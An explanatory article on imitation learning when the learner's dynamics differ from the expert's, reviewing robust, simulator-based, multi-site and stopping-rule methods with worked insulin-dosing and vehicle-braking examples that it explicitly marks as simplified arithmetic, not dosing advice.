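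Planning can also take the learner to states where the demonstrations give little evidence about the reward. Villin and colleagues note that demonstrations provide no information about the reward in states that no policy can reach under the expert's dynamics. With finite records, the same problem affects states that the expert could reach but avoided. A hospital with excellent glucose control may have almost no readings of 40 mg/dL, so a flexible reward learned from its charts may penalize them too little, even though a sensitive patient could reach that level after one ordinary dose of insulin.

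Designers can reduce this risk by adding limits they already know, such as a large penalty for any reading below 70 or for any collision. This brings back some of the reward design that demonstrations were supposed to avoid, but it is much easier to agree that a reading of 40 is dangerous than to set every trade-off by hand. The learner must still predict which actions would break a limit. If it has neither a reliable model nor a safe way to practise, it has to choose actions that remain acceptable across a range of possible dynamics.

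## What can be done with little or no data from the learner's own setting?

A new hospital has few charts of its own, and a car maker has no recordings of customers driving a van it hasn't sold yet. Either may still have an imperfect simulator, demonstrations from several other places, or a handful of local records. The methods below use these sources, and each makes assumptions in place of the missing data. The insulin examples are again simplified arithmetic, not dosing advice.

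### Training against an opponent

Robust training prepares a policy for a range of possible dynamics. In the algorithm that Viano and colleagues propose, the learner shares control with an opponent. At each step, the learner acts with probability α. With probability 1−α, the opponent takes over and makes the worst available move. The learner must match the expert's state visits despite this interference. Training repeats three steps:

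1. Calculate how often the learner and the opponent together visit each state under the learner's dynamics.
2. Raise the reward for states they visit less often than the expert did, and lower it for states they visit more often.
3. Find the learner's best policy for the new reward, and the opponent's most damaging response.

After training, the learner acts alone.

In the earlier three-state example, a learner that matched the expert's states had to choose the bad action 10% of the time to reproduce visits that the expert made through bad luck. If an opponent has control 10% of the time, its moves account for those visits, so the learner can always choose the good action and still match the records. In its own setting, the learner then earns 9 instead of 7.2. In the hospital with reliable pumps, the opponent would take the place of the jammed pumps, and the learner would treat every patient.

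The opponent's share of control has to be about right. If it were only 5%, the learner would still choose the bad action about 5% of the time and earn about 8.05.

An opponent that is too strong makes the learner overcautious in many tasks. If the opponent might give a large dose of insulin at any moment, the learner has a reason to keep glucose well above 120 mg/dL, so that one wrong dose can't cause a dangerous low. In a ward where such errors never happen, this caution would only make patients spend longer with high glucose.

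The three-state example is also unusually favourable. In general, the limit on the loss is higher for the robust algorithm than for ordinary state matching, because it includes an extra term, 2(1−α)R/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and an opponent that has control 10% of the time, this term alone is 20, the largest possible loss. Viano and colleagues prove a tighter limit for the robust algorithm only when no policy can match the expert's states exactly and α is suitably chosen.

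They tested the algorithm on four grid worlds and on ObjectWorld, a grid where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. Each move normally went one square in the chosen direction but sometimes ended on a random square anywhere on the grid. The chance of this was 0 to 20% for the expert and 0 to 10% for the learner.

Ordinary state matching earned less reward as the expert's moves became less reliable than the learner's, while the robust algorithm's reward stayed much closer to that of a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert's moves were rarely random, the robust algorithm sometimes did slightly worse than ordinary matching. The main results use the best-performing of four opponent strengths, from 5% to 20%, but a hospital would have to choose one without seeing the results.

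### How strong should the opponent be?

Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1−α to about half the estimated distance d between the two sets of dynamics. In the three-state example, d is 0.2, so this rule gives the correct value of 10%.

This rule can fail badly for glucose, because a consistent difference of only 1 mg/dL can make d equal to 2, as in the earlier example. The opponent would then control every decision. Before using the rule, a hospital would have to group readings into ranges that matter clinically, such as low, normal and high.

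The opponent also can't reproduce every mismatch, because it can only take actions that the learner could take. Suppose it can release a car's brake but not press the accelerator. To make a car on a dry road slow down as gradually as one with a quarter of the grip, it would have to release the brake three quarters of the time. If it had control only 10% of the time, the average stopping distance from 20 m/s would increase from about 25 m to 28 m, compared with 102 m on the slippery road in the earlier example.

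Step 1 requires knowing the learner's own dynamics, so the algorithm is designed for a learner that knows its own setting but not the expert's. A hospital with few charts may not know how its own patients respond to treatment.

### Practising in a wrong simulator

*Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the opponent to a problem where the demonstrations come from the setting in which the policy will be used, but the learner can practise only in a simulator with different dynamics. For example, a hospital might have glucose curves for a few of its own patients, without the doses, and a simulator built from another hospital's patients. The learner uses adversarial imitation to match the pairs of successive states in the demonstrations while the opponent interferes.

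The tests used five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations for each. The standard simulator represented the real world, and the learner practised in a version where the robot's mass or joint friction was between half and twice the correct value. With a suitable α, the policies transferred better than those trained without an opponent. They were also more robust when the mass or friction was changed again during testing.

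Finding a suitable α meant comparing eight values, from no opponent to one in control 10% of the time, by running the finished policies in the stand-in for the real world. This takes much less real experience than training there, but a hospital would have to try up to eight untested dosing policies on patients.

They also suggest running a policy known to be safe in both the simulator and the real setting, then comparing the results. A hospital could do this with its existing protocol, since its charts already contain the real results. But the comparison would only cover doses the protocol gives.

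In 2020, Jiang, Pang and Yu, in *Offline Imitation Learning with a Misspecified Simulator*, proposed a method that depends less on the simulator. HIDIL uses the simulator to choose a goal a few steps ahead, and real demonstrations to choose the action:

1. Set the simulator to the current real state and run a policy trained there for five steps.
2. Of the states it reaches, choose the one that a classifier rates as most like where the expert would go.
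3. Use an inverse dynamics model, trained on the real demonstrations, to find the action that leads towards that state.

Suppose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit of insulin in the simulator but by 80 in the hospital's patients. The simulated policy gives two doses of 1 unit to bring glucose from 200 to 120. In the hospital's records, 1 unit is enough for the same drop, so the inverse dynamics model gives 1 unit. The simulator is wrong about the dose, but its target of 120 is still sensible.

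Jiang and colleagues tested HIDIL on four simulated robots, with ten demonstrations for each. They changed gravity, friction or density to 0.5, 1.5 or 2 times the simulator's value, and left out cases where the expert itself did badly.

| Method | Average score, as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|
| HIDIL | 78.1% |
| Similar method that looks one step ahead | 64.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 55.0% |
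| Earlier method that trains its simulator policy without the demonstrations | 32.8% |

The last method did worse than cloning, which used no simulator at all, so adding a wrong simulator can do more harm than good.

HIDIL trains several inverse dynamics models and measures how much they disagree. In some tests, a sudden rise in disagreement coincided with a drop in performance, so designers could use the rise to decide when to stop training without running real trials. But the method requires copying the current real state into the simulator. For insulin dosing, that state includes the amount of insulin still active from earlier doses, which a patient's chart may not record.

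### Demonstrations from several hospitals

A hospital with no records of its own may be able to train a clone on charts from several others, but the clone can learn patterns that don't hold in the new hospital. For example, if patients with some unrelated condition happened to receive ventilators more often in the hospitals that supplied the data, the clone may treat that condition as a reason for ventilation.

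In 2021, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, proposed a way to ignore such patterns. Their method, ICIL, separates the features that determine the expert's action from those that vary by site. It has four parts:

1. A network shared by all the hospitals extracts the features that the policy will use. A classifier tries to work out from these features which hospital a patient came from, and the network learns to make that impossible.
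2. A separate network for each hospital extracts the site-specific features. Training discourages any overlap between these and the shared features.
3. Other networks predict how the features will change after each action, and reconstruct the next observation from those predictions. All the hospitals use the same model for the shared features, but each has its own for the site-specific ones.
4. The policy learns to predict the clinicians' actions from the shared features alone. To limit compounding error, it also receives a penalty for actions that the models expect to lead to observations unlike those in the records.

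Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on the decision to put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. They took three groups of 2,000 patients from one database, MIMIC-III, and used two for training and one for testing. They made the groups into different "environments" by adding artificial noise variables, which matched the clinicians' decisions 10% of the time in one training group, 20% in the other and 80% in the test group.

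If such a variable has only two values, a policy that does the opposite of what it indicates agrees with clinicians 90% and 80% of the time in training, but only 20% of the time in the test. Training therefore strongly favors a clone that relies on this pattern, even though the pattern reverses in the test.

ICIL matched the clinicians on 85.5% of test decisions, compared with 78.3% for behaviour cloning and 79.4% for the best of the other methods. Its area under the curve was 0.856, compared with 0.762 for cloning. The area under the curve is the probability that a policy gives a higher ventilation score to a case where clinicians ventilated the patient than to one where they didn't.

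These results, averaged over ten runs, are good evidence that ICIL can ignore a misleading variable. However, they measure agreement with clinicians rather than patient outcomes, and the researchers invented the variables that the policy needed to ignore.

### What if patients respond differently?

ICIL doesn't solve the problem of a changed response to treatment. It allows only the dynamics of the site-specific features to differ, although Bica and colleagues describe it as coping with dynamics mismatch. For the features that determine the expert's action, T must be the same everywhere. If a new hospital's patients are twice as sensitive to insulin, ICIL will still give 2 units at a reading of 200, as a clone would.

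The network could even discard information that the policy needs. Suppose one of the training hospitals has more patients who are sensitive to insulin. A feature that measures sensitivity would help the classifier identify the hospital, so training would push the network to remove that feature, even though it determines the right dose. ICIL's assumptions rule this out by requiring the relevant features to be equally common in every hospital, but real hospitals often treat different mixes of patients.

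The same limit applies to driving. Bica and colleagues give the example of weather that changes while the driving behaviour and dynamics stay the same, which could be true of light rain but not of ice.

In 2022, Chae and colleagues proposed a method for robust imitation across several dynamics. It uses demonstrations from experts who act under different dynamics, such as the two clinicians from the previous section, who gave 2 units of insulin at a glucose of 200 to ordinary patients and 1 unit to sensitive ones. The difference in doses would violate ICIL's assumptions, but in this method it gives the policy useful information.

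A single policy must still choose a dose when the patient's type is unknown. A dose of 1.5 units would be a reasonable compromise, bringing an ordinary patient to 140 and a sensitive one to 80. Copying each expert half the time would be much worse, because half of the sensitive patients would get 2 units and fall to 40.

The demonstrations have to cover these different responses, which is easier to arrange in a driving simulator than in a hospital.

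### Correcting a simulator with real results

A small sample of real transitions can help correct a simulator before the learner trains in it. Viano and colleagues (2022) describe a method by Desai and colleagues (2020) that brings a simulator closer to the real environment by interacting with that environment during training.

Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL in a simulator, but ten 1-unit doses given to the hospital's patients lower it by an average of 80 mg/dL each. A simple correction is to double every dose before passing it to the simulator. One unit then lowers simulated glucose by 80 mg/dL, and a policy trained in the corrected simulator learns to give 1 unit when glucose is 200 mg/dL. If the drop has a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL across doses, ten doses are enough to estimate the average with a standard error of about 6 mg/dL.

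The correction may be wrong for doses outside the sample. If insulin's effect levels off above 1 unit in these patients, doubling every dose would overstate the effect of larger doses. Similarly, data from straight-line braking can correct a car simulator's brakes but may leave its steering wrong.

A car maker can fill such gaps on a test track, but a hospital is limited to the results of its normal care.

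### One good local example

A hospital may have ordinary charts of mixed quality, and a few that its clinicians recognise as examples of excellent care. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, combine this kind of local data with a much larger set of recordings from elsewhere. Their method, AdaptDICE, learns only from recordings:

1. A classifier learns to tell the labelled expert demonstration from the rest of the local data. Its output provides a reward for each local state and action.
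2. Two networks translate local states and actions into their nearest equivalents in the other setting. They learn to make the other setting's estimates of long-term value consistent with the local rewards and transitions.
3. Each local action receives one weight based on the local data and another based on the other setting's data.
4. The policy clones the local actions, giving more importance to those with a high combined weight.

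The outside data therefore only affect which local actions the policy copies. This is a sensible precaution when the same action has different effects in the two settings, but it leaves the policy with no examples of better actions that no one took locally.

The combined weight is

w = βw_other + (1−β)w_local,

where β is larger when the other setting's weights seem more accurate. If the average errors are 0.3 for the other setting and 0.1 for the local data, β is 0.25.

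The true errors are unknown, so the algorithm uses its latest local weights in place of the correct ones. It estimates the local error from how much those weights have changed since the previous training step. A local estimate that has settled on the wrong answer will therefore look accurate.

Chu and colleagues tested AdaptDICE on six simulated robot tasks. The local data consisted of one labelled expert demonstration and 60 or 101 unlabelled ones, most of which showed random behaviour. The other robot supplied 2,400 demonstrations. The table gives average scores over five runs.

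| Task | Other robot's weights only | Local weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,039 | 2,534 | 2,290 |
| Ant | 1,048 | 3,922 | 3,673 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | −2 | 4,171 |
| Lifting a block | 4.3 | 11.9 | 38.5 |
| Opening a door | 60.1 | 58.1 | 139.5 |
| Wiping a table | 2.9 | 13.9 | 19.7 |

Combining the two was clearly better for lifting a block and opening a door. It also had by far the highest average on Half-Cheetah, although the standard deviation across runs was 2,659. On Hopper and Ant, training on the local data alone worked slightly better, so a hospital should compare any transfer method with one trained only on its own records.

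More local data also helped considerably. Half-Cheetah's score rose to 9,296 with five labelled demonstrations instead of one, and to 10,106 with five times as many unlabelled ones. Collecting more ordinary charts may therefore be as useful as asking clinicians to label more of them. However, those charts would not contain the random behaviour used in these tests, and if only one patient is labelled, the classifier could treat that patient's unusual features as signs of good care.

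### Adapting from a short history

In *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) tested a policy that adapts to new dynamics without further training. They changed the controller of a real robot arm, the software that turns the policy's commands into motor forces. A stiff controller pushes hard towards the commanded position, while a compliant one gives way when it meets resistance, so the same command can produce different movements.

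The best strategy can also change with the controller. A person plugging in a USB connector with a compliant controller can press it against the port and feel around for the opening. With a stiff controller, the connector jams, so the person has to line it up first. Converting the old commands to produce the same forces would only repeat the old strategy.

Before the policy starts a task, it receives three expert demonstrations made with the new controller. These include camera images, the commands and the positions the arm reached. A network compresses 128 moments from the demonstrations into a summary, which the policy uses throughout the task. The policy had learned from 2,880 demonstrations covering four tasks, six types of controller and four settings of each.

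The researchers then tested combinations of task and controller that were missing from the training data. The table shows how often the arm succeeded.

| What the policy knew about the controller | No demonstrations of this combination | Five demonstrations added to training |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact settings | 12% | 34% |
| A model of how it responds to commands | 27% | 47% |
| Expert demonstrations of another task | 50% | 69% |

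Knowing the dynamics was much less useful than seeing how an expert dealt with them. A learner that plans could, in principle, work out a new strategy from an accurate model and a goal, but an imitation policy has to learn from examples how experts change their strategy when the dynamics change. MVAdapt could make good use of a vehicle's measurements, perhaps because its training included demonstrations in 27 vehicles.

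When the researchers left one type of controller out of training, the method succeeded in 50.3% of trials with that type, compared with 17.5% for a policy trained on the pooled data without any information about the controller. The trials used a physical robot arm, which is rare among the methods in this section, but the results come from only one laboratory.

The history also has to include events that the dynamics affect. Demonstrations of the arm touching objects gave a 50% success rate, but movements through empty space gave only 30%, however many moments the history included. Similarly, if a car has only braked gently, its past movements don't show whether the road is slippery, because braking at 1.5 m/s² works equally well on a dry road and on one with a friction coefficient of 0.2, where the limit is about 2 m/s².

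### Which assumptions can a hospital or a fleet check?

| Method | Main assumption | Hospital | Vehicle fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with an opponent | The opponent's interference covers the mismatch | Can compare the model with its charts, but only for doses in current use | Can compare the model with track tests |
| HIDIL | Local demonstrations show how to reach the simulator's goals | Can test dose predictions on charts kept out of training | Can test the predicted controls on a track |
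| ICIL | Actions have the same effects at every site | Can compare average responses, but may miss rare patients | Can compare braking and steering |
| Simulator correction | Real data cover the actions the policy will take | Can find the gaps but may be unable to fill them | Can find the gaps and collect more data |
| AdaptDICE | Local records include good actions, and the labelled example is typical | Can ask clinicians to review charts | Can ask expert drivers to review recordings |
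| Adapting from history | The history shows how experts handle the new dynamics | Can check which treatments and responses it includes | Can record a driver performing chosen manoeuvres |

ICIL's assumption is easy to check roughly. Suppose 1 unit of insulin lowers glucose by an average of 40 mg/dL in the hospitals that supplied the data, with a standard deviation of 20. If the average drop in a new hospital is 80, ten patients would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Detecting an average of 44 would take far more patients, since even with 100 the standard error is 2, half the difference.

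Charts can also be misleading because clinicians choose who gets each dose. If they give less insulin to patients they believe are sensitive to it, the patients who receive 2 units will mostly have ordinary sensitivity. Their results could match those at the other hospitals even if the new hospital has many more patients who are sensitive to insulin. The comparison should therefore include patients who received smaller doses and account for why clinicians chose those doses.

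Even if a hospital estimates the average response to a treatment correctly, it can miss a small group of patients for whom the treatment is dangerous. If one patient in a hundred is unusually sensitive, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The hospital would need 299 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one, and it would still have to recognise that patient's response as more than an unusual reading.

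## How can a copied policy be tested before use, and when should it stop?

The easiest test of a copied policy is to count how often it agrees with the expert's recorded actions. This test can't detect a dynamics mismatch. A clone that matches every recorded dose scores 100%, even if one of those doses, such as 2 units of insulin at a glucose reading of 200 mg/dL, would be dangerous for the more sensitive patient in the earlier example. The calculation uses only the expert's states and actions, so the new patients' responses can't affect it. (The insulin examples are still simplified arithmetic, not dosing advice.)

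Agreement with clinicians in the new hospital is more informative. If they give 1 unit at 200 and the clone gives 2, someone can ask why. But local clinicians may share the expert's habits even though their patients respond differently, or they may disagree with the expert for reasons unrelated to how patients respond.

### Do patients do better when clinicians agree with the policy?

Some researchers plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy would have given. If the curve is U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses match, the policy looks good. Such evidence supported the AI Clinician.

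Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, drew these curves for three sepsis policies from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. One policy was learned from the data, one chose doses at random, and one never gave treatment. All three produced a U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

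The curve for never treating only shows that sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. The other two curves look similar because the researchers grouped the doses so that most groups held doses much smaller than the largest ones. On the plot, recommending one of these small doses was almost the same as recommending nothing.

### Reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation is a more principled approach. Its most common form, importance weighting, gives each recorded patient the weight

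w = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ),

where π is the policy under test, π_b is the clinicians' policy, and the product runs over all the decisions in the patient's stay. The estimated return is the average of w times each patient's actual return.

Suppose 100 patients have a reading of 200, and clinicians give 2 units to a randomly chosen 20 of them. The policy under test always gives 2 units. Those 20 patients each get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other 80 get a weight of zero. If 15 of the 20 reach the target range, the estimated share of patients who would reach it under the policy is 5 × 15 / 100, or 75%.

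The probability of a patient's whole history is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Changing the policy changes only the action probabilities, so the transition probabilities T appear in both the numerator and the denominator of each weight and cancel. No one has to model how patients respond, but the estimate applies only to the hospital where the data were collected. To estimate the return in a new hospital from the expert's records, each weight would also need the factor T_L(s'|s,a)/T_E(s'|s,a) for every step, and that ratio is unknown.

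With a perfect clone, every weight is 1, and the estimate is the average result for the expert's patients. Even if that average is excellent, it doesn't measure how patients at the new hospital would fare.

### How quickly local records run out

A hospital can avoid this problem by using its own charts, but very few of them may be useful. If a policy always gives the same action in the same state, a patient's stay has zero weight in the estimate once the clinicians choose a different action. If the policy and the clinicians agree half the time, independently at each of 10 decisions, the chance that they agree on all 10 is 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 stays count. If 20% of such patients die, an estimate of their death rate from 10 stays has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

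The table gives the expected number of matching stays out of 10,000, for 40 hours of treatment.

| Agreement at each decision | One decision every four hours | One decision every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 1,074 | 1 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 148 |

Agreement may be higher when decisions are more frequent, because clinicians don't change every dose every hour. The interval between decisions affects how much data the evaluation can use, so *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) tests policies on records divided into other intervals as well as the one they were trained on.

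The same shortage occurs in real patient records. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the clinicians' actions to differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

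Policies that choose partly at random avoid most of the zeros, but a few patients can still dominate the estimate. The effective sample size measures this problem. It is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an effective sample size of 1.9 for their proposed policy, from 500 patients. One patient had about two thirds of the total weight, even though the researchers had capped extreme ratios. They also use a second estimate, based on a fitted model of long-term value, to which this figure doesn't apply.

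Local charts are most useful for testing a copied policy when local clinicians treat patients much as the expert did. If local clinicians have learned to give their more sensitive patients 1 unit at 200, few of their charts will show what happens after 2 units. Local data are therefore likely to be scarcest for the doses that most need testing.

### Estimates that favour the wrong policy

Researchers have several ways to make the estimates less erratic, but each has drawbacks. One is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which adds some bias. Another is to fill gaps in the data with a model of how patients respond. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, survival scored up to 100 points and death as low as −100, with later outcomes discounted. The clinicians' policy was worth about 30, and it would have been worth about 50 if no one had died. The model's estimate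 for the learned policy was about 70, which would have required every patient to survive and to leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

The learned policy looked better than the clinicians' when the estimate combined weights with the model. With weights alone, that advantage disappeared, and never treating anyone looked like the best policy. The estimate for never treating was based only on patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they had been less ill to begin with.

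*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) presents a later system for treating sepsis and deliberately avoids off-policy evaluation. It argues that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients would get a misleadingly high score, because clinicians rarely withhold treatment from them, so the patients who died would have weights near zero. The AI Clinician's developers defended their use of importance weighting in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), but they also described off-policy evaluation as very difficult.

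Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to inspect the weights, to test policies that stay close to what clinicians already do, and to ask clinicians whether the recommendations make sense. Clinicians would immediately reject a policy of never treating sepsis, however well it scored.

### Learning from the treatments that clinicians avoid

The absence of a dose from local charts may be a clue about its effects. Local clinicians may never give 2 units at 200 because they know it would harm their patients. Inverse Transition Learning uses such clues to estimate the transition dynamics. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023), an early version of the work, states that the method assumes the designers know the reward and the clinicians' choices are close to the best available.

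The usual way to estimate T is to count how often each next state followed each action. If clinicians never took an action, the counts are zero and the estimate treats every next state as equally likely. Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, add two constraints for each state in the records:

- Any action that the clinicians took must be worth at least ε more than any action they never took.
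- If the clinicians took several actions, the values of those actions must be within ε of each other.

The values depend on T, so these constraints rule out some possible dynamics. Suppose local clinicians always give 1 unit at 200, and 90% of their patients reach the target range. If reaching the range is worth 10 and missing it is worth 0, then 1 unit is worth 9. With ε = 2, a dose of 2 units can be worth at most 7, so the hospital can infer that at most 70% of patients would reach the range with 2 units, even though no one gave that dose.

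The basic method finds the dynamics that satisfy the constraints and stay as close as possible to the counts. The Bayesian version draws thousands of possible dynamics that satisfy the constraints, in proportion to how well they fit the data. These draws make up the posterior, and their spread shows how much remains uncertain.

Benac and colleagues use the posterior to predict whether a plan will work. They draw two possible dynamics from it, find the best policy for each, and calculate how much would be lost by using the second policy if the first dynamics were true. The average loss over many pairs is called the Bayesian regret. If it is small, the remaining uncertainty about T hardly matters for the decision.

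### The intensive-care test

Researchers tested the method on 1,684 intensive-care admissions of patients with low blood pressure, which supplied about 100,000 transitions. They defined 36 patient states by blood oxygen, blood pressure, kidney function and consciousness, and four treatment options that included fluids and vasopressors. They estimated the dynamics, planned a policy and measured how often it chose an acceptable action. They then repeated the test with a different reward.

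| Method of estimating the dynamics | Acceptable actions, original reward | Acceptable actions, new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only | 52% | 58% |
| Earlier method that models clinicians as favouring better actions | 56% | 68% |
| Inverse Transition Learning | 100% | 97% |
| Posterior without the constraints | 51% | 58% |
| Posterior with the constraints | 100% | 90% |

The scores of 100% are partly a result of the constraints, which force the planned policy to choose among actions that the clinicians took. When the reward changed, the Bayesian regret under the constrained posterior rose from 2.49 to 2.80, and the share of acceptable actions fell from 100% to 90%. A useful warning signal should rise as the share of acceptable actions falls, as the regret did here, but this comparison covers only two tasks. It also isn't clear how patients would have fared, since no one knows their true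 dynamics.

Benac and colleagues use "transfer" to mean a change of reward with the same patients. They justify this by arguing that the human body responds to treatment in largely the same way everywhere, while clinical goals vary. The trials in Zambia and East Africa are a reason for caution about that assumption. When the reward changed in ten randomly generated environments, the Bayesian version chose acceptable actions in 38% of states, compared with 46% for simple counting.

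A hospital could adapt the method to test a copied policy by estimating the posterior from its own charts, running the policy under each of the sampled dynamics, and counting how often the results were bad. No one appears to have tested this. If clinicians never give a drug for reasons other than its effects, such as the pharmacy not stocking it, the constraints will wrongly make the drug look ineffective. Because the method assumes that local clinicians are nearly optimal, it also can't show that a copied policy is better than they are.

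### Testing a car before it meets traffic

Car makers have more ways to test a copied policy because they can create realistic conditions without endangering anyone. These tests differ in whether the policy's actions affect what happens next.

In the simplest kind of replay, engineers feed the policy recorded camera images and other inputs, then compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. The recording stays the same whatever the policy chooses, so replay can reveal an observation change, such as a camera in a new position, but it can't reveal longer braking distances. If the policy brakes too late for a loaded van, the next image still comes from the recorded car, which braked in time.

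In closed-loop simulation, the simulator works out the result of each action and feeds the new state back to the policy. Engineers can measure the van's mass, brake delay and tyre friction, put these values into the simulator, and vary them. This can reveal combinations that are dangerous even though each difference alone is harmless.

Testing only one change in dynamics at a time can miss collisions that happen when changes combine. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and the copied policy commands full braking 35 m from an obstacle. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds late on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car stops in about 31.5 m. If the brakes respond normally but the friction coefficient is 0.65, it stops in about 31.4 m. With both the delay and the lower friction, it needs 37.4 m and hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

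A track test uses the real vehicle, so it includes effects that the simulator's designers left out, such as brakes that weaken as they heat up. It is also the natural place to measure values for the simulator. If the van stops from 20 m/s in 25.5 m after its brakes take hold, the friction coefficient is 400/(2 × 9.81 × 25.5), or about 0.8. But track time limits the number of runs. If the van passes 30 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

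| Test | Mismatch it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | Changed observations | Any change in the effects of actions |
| Simulated car in replayed traffic | Differences in the vehicle or road, if the simulator has the right values | Reactions of other drivers, who follow their recorded paths |
| Closed-loop simulation with reacting traffic | The same differences, plus changes in traffic that the simulated drivers can reproduce | Effects missing from the simulator |
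| Track test | Real differences in brakes, tyres, load and delay | Rare events and ordinary traffic |

Track and simulator tests work best together. Engineers can measure the vehicle on a track, use the simulator to find the conditions in which the policy comes closest to failing, and then check a few of those conditions on the track. If the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 31 m and the van needs 36 m, the simulator's other results are also in doubt. Simulated tests of systems such as MVAdapt lack this final track check.

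### Stopping when the demonstrations no longer help

No set of tests will cover every condition, so a policy may also need a rule for when to stop and hand over. In May 2026, Goel and colleagues proposed such a rule in *Learning When to Stop*. The learner has demonstrations from the expert's setting that include actions, and recordings of the same expert in the learner's setting that show only the states. For example, a car maker might have full records from its own fleet and dashcam videos from a new city.

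The aim is a policy that rarely stops in the expert's setting and that, before it stops in the new one, does about as well as the expert would there. Either aim is easy to achieve alone, by always stopping or by never stopping. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the method works as follows:

1. Find all the candidate policies that match every recorded action of the expert.
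2. Choose any one of them as the base policy.
3. Choose a small group of the others as validators. On the recordings from the new setting, the validators should disagree with the base policy at least as early as almost any other candidate would.
4. Run the base policy for as long as every validator agrees with it, and stop at the first disagreement.

Suppose the expert's records contain glucose readings up to 240 mg/dL. One candidate policy gives one unit of insulin for every 40 mg/dL above 120, and another does the same but never gives more than 3 units. Both fit the records perfectly. At a reading of 320, one gives 5 units and the other gives 3. The learner stops there because the demonstrations don't show which dose the expert would have chosen.

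### Why a few validators are enough

The expert's true policy is also among the candidates, since it matches the expert's own records. If a validator always disagrees no later than the expert would, the learner stops before it makes a choice the expert wouldn't have made. But no one knows which candidate is the expert's policy.

Suppose we draw nine validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution of policies. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger disagrees before all nine validators is at most 1 in 10. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to turn this into a way of choosing validators that works against every possible challenger. The number of validators needed depends on the acceptable error and the required confidence, and doesn't grow with the number of steps or candidate policies.

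Their theorem limits both the stopping rate in the expert's setting and the extra cost in the new one. With equal numbers of the two kinds of recording, both limits are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving them takes about four times as much data. The guarantee can be loose. With a million candidate policies, 60,000 recordings of each kind and 95% confidence, it allows the policy to stop in up to 6.5% of runs in the expert's setting, and it allows an extra cost in the new setting of up to 28% of the largest possible cost of a run.

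If the expert chooses partly at random, a single disagreement means little, so the learner adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold. This needs much more data. Halving the errors can take up to 32 times as many demonstrations with actions, and Goel and colleagues prove that it takes at least eight times as many in the worst case.

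### What the stopping rule can't detect

The rule detects states in which the demonstrations leave the expert's action uncertain, but not familiar states in which that action has a new effect. At a reading of 200, every candidate gives 2 units because the records show that dose. No validator disagrees, so the learner gives the dose and the sensitive patient's reading falls to 40. That reading may be unfamiliar enough to make the learner stop, but only after the patient has been harmed.

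This doesn't break the guarantee, since the expert would also have given 2 units. Similarly, if the car's state doesn't show that the road is slippery, the car begins braking at 35 m, in full agreement with its validators.

The expert may also adapt to the new setting. If clinicians in the new hospital give 1 unit at 200, where the expert in the demonstrations gave 2, they are following a different policy. Goel and colleagues extend their guarantee to this situation, but the limits then depend on whether some candidate policy comes close to both experts. A policy that uses only the reading cannot give both 1 unit and 2 units at 200, although one that also receives the patient's sensitivity could.

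The theorem also doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the new setting. If that setting is very different, the policy may stop almost every time, which is safe by its own measure but of little use.

The only experiment used LunarLander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing on a pad. The demonstrations came from calm conditions, and the new setting added wind and a stronger initial push. The researchers used 30 recordings of each kind and replaced the exact method of choosing validators with a simpler one that picked three. Across 20 trials, they found thresholds at which the learner almost never handed control to the expert in calm conditions but often did in the wind. The expert then landed the craft. The paper mentions self-driving cars and sepsis treatment only as examples.

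### What stopping costs

Both guarantees rest on very favorable assumptions about stopping. One counts only the costs incurred before the policy stops, so stopping itself adds no cost. The other includes later costs but assumes that the expert takes over immediately.

A moving car can't simply stop making decisions, because at 20 m/s it travels 60 m in the three seconds a passenger takes to look up and grip the wheel. If no one is available to take over, the car needs a fallback, such as slowing down and pulling over, that also works under the new dynamics. Gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² works even on the slippery road, but stopping from 20 m/s then takes 133 m and about 13 seconds. The car must therefore decide to stop at least 133 m before it reaches the obstacle it is unsure about.

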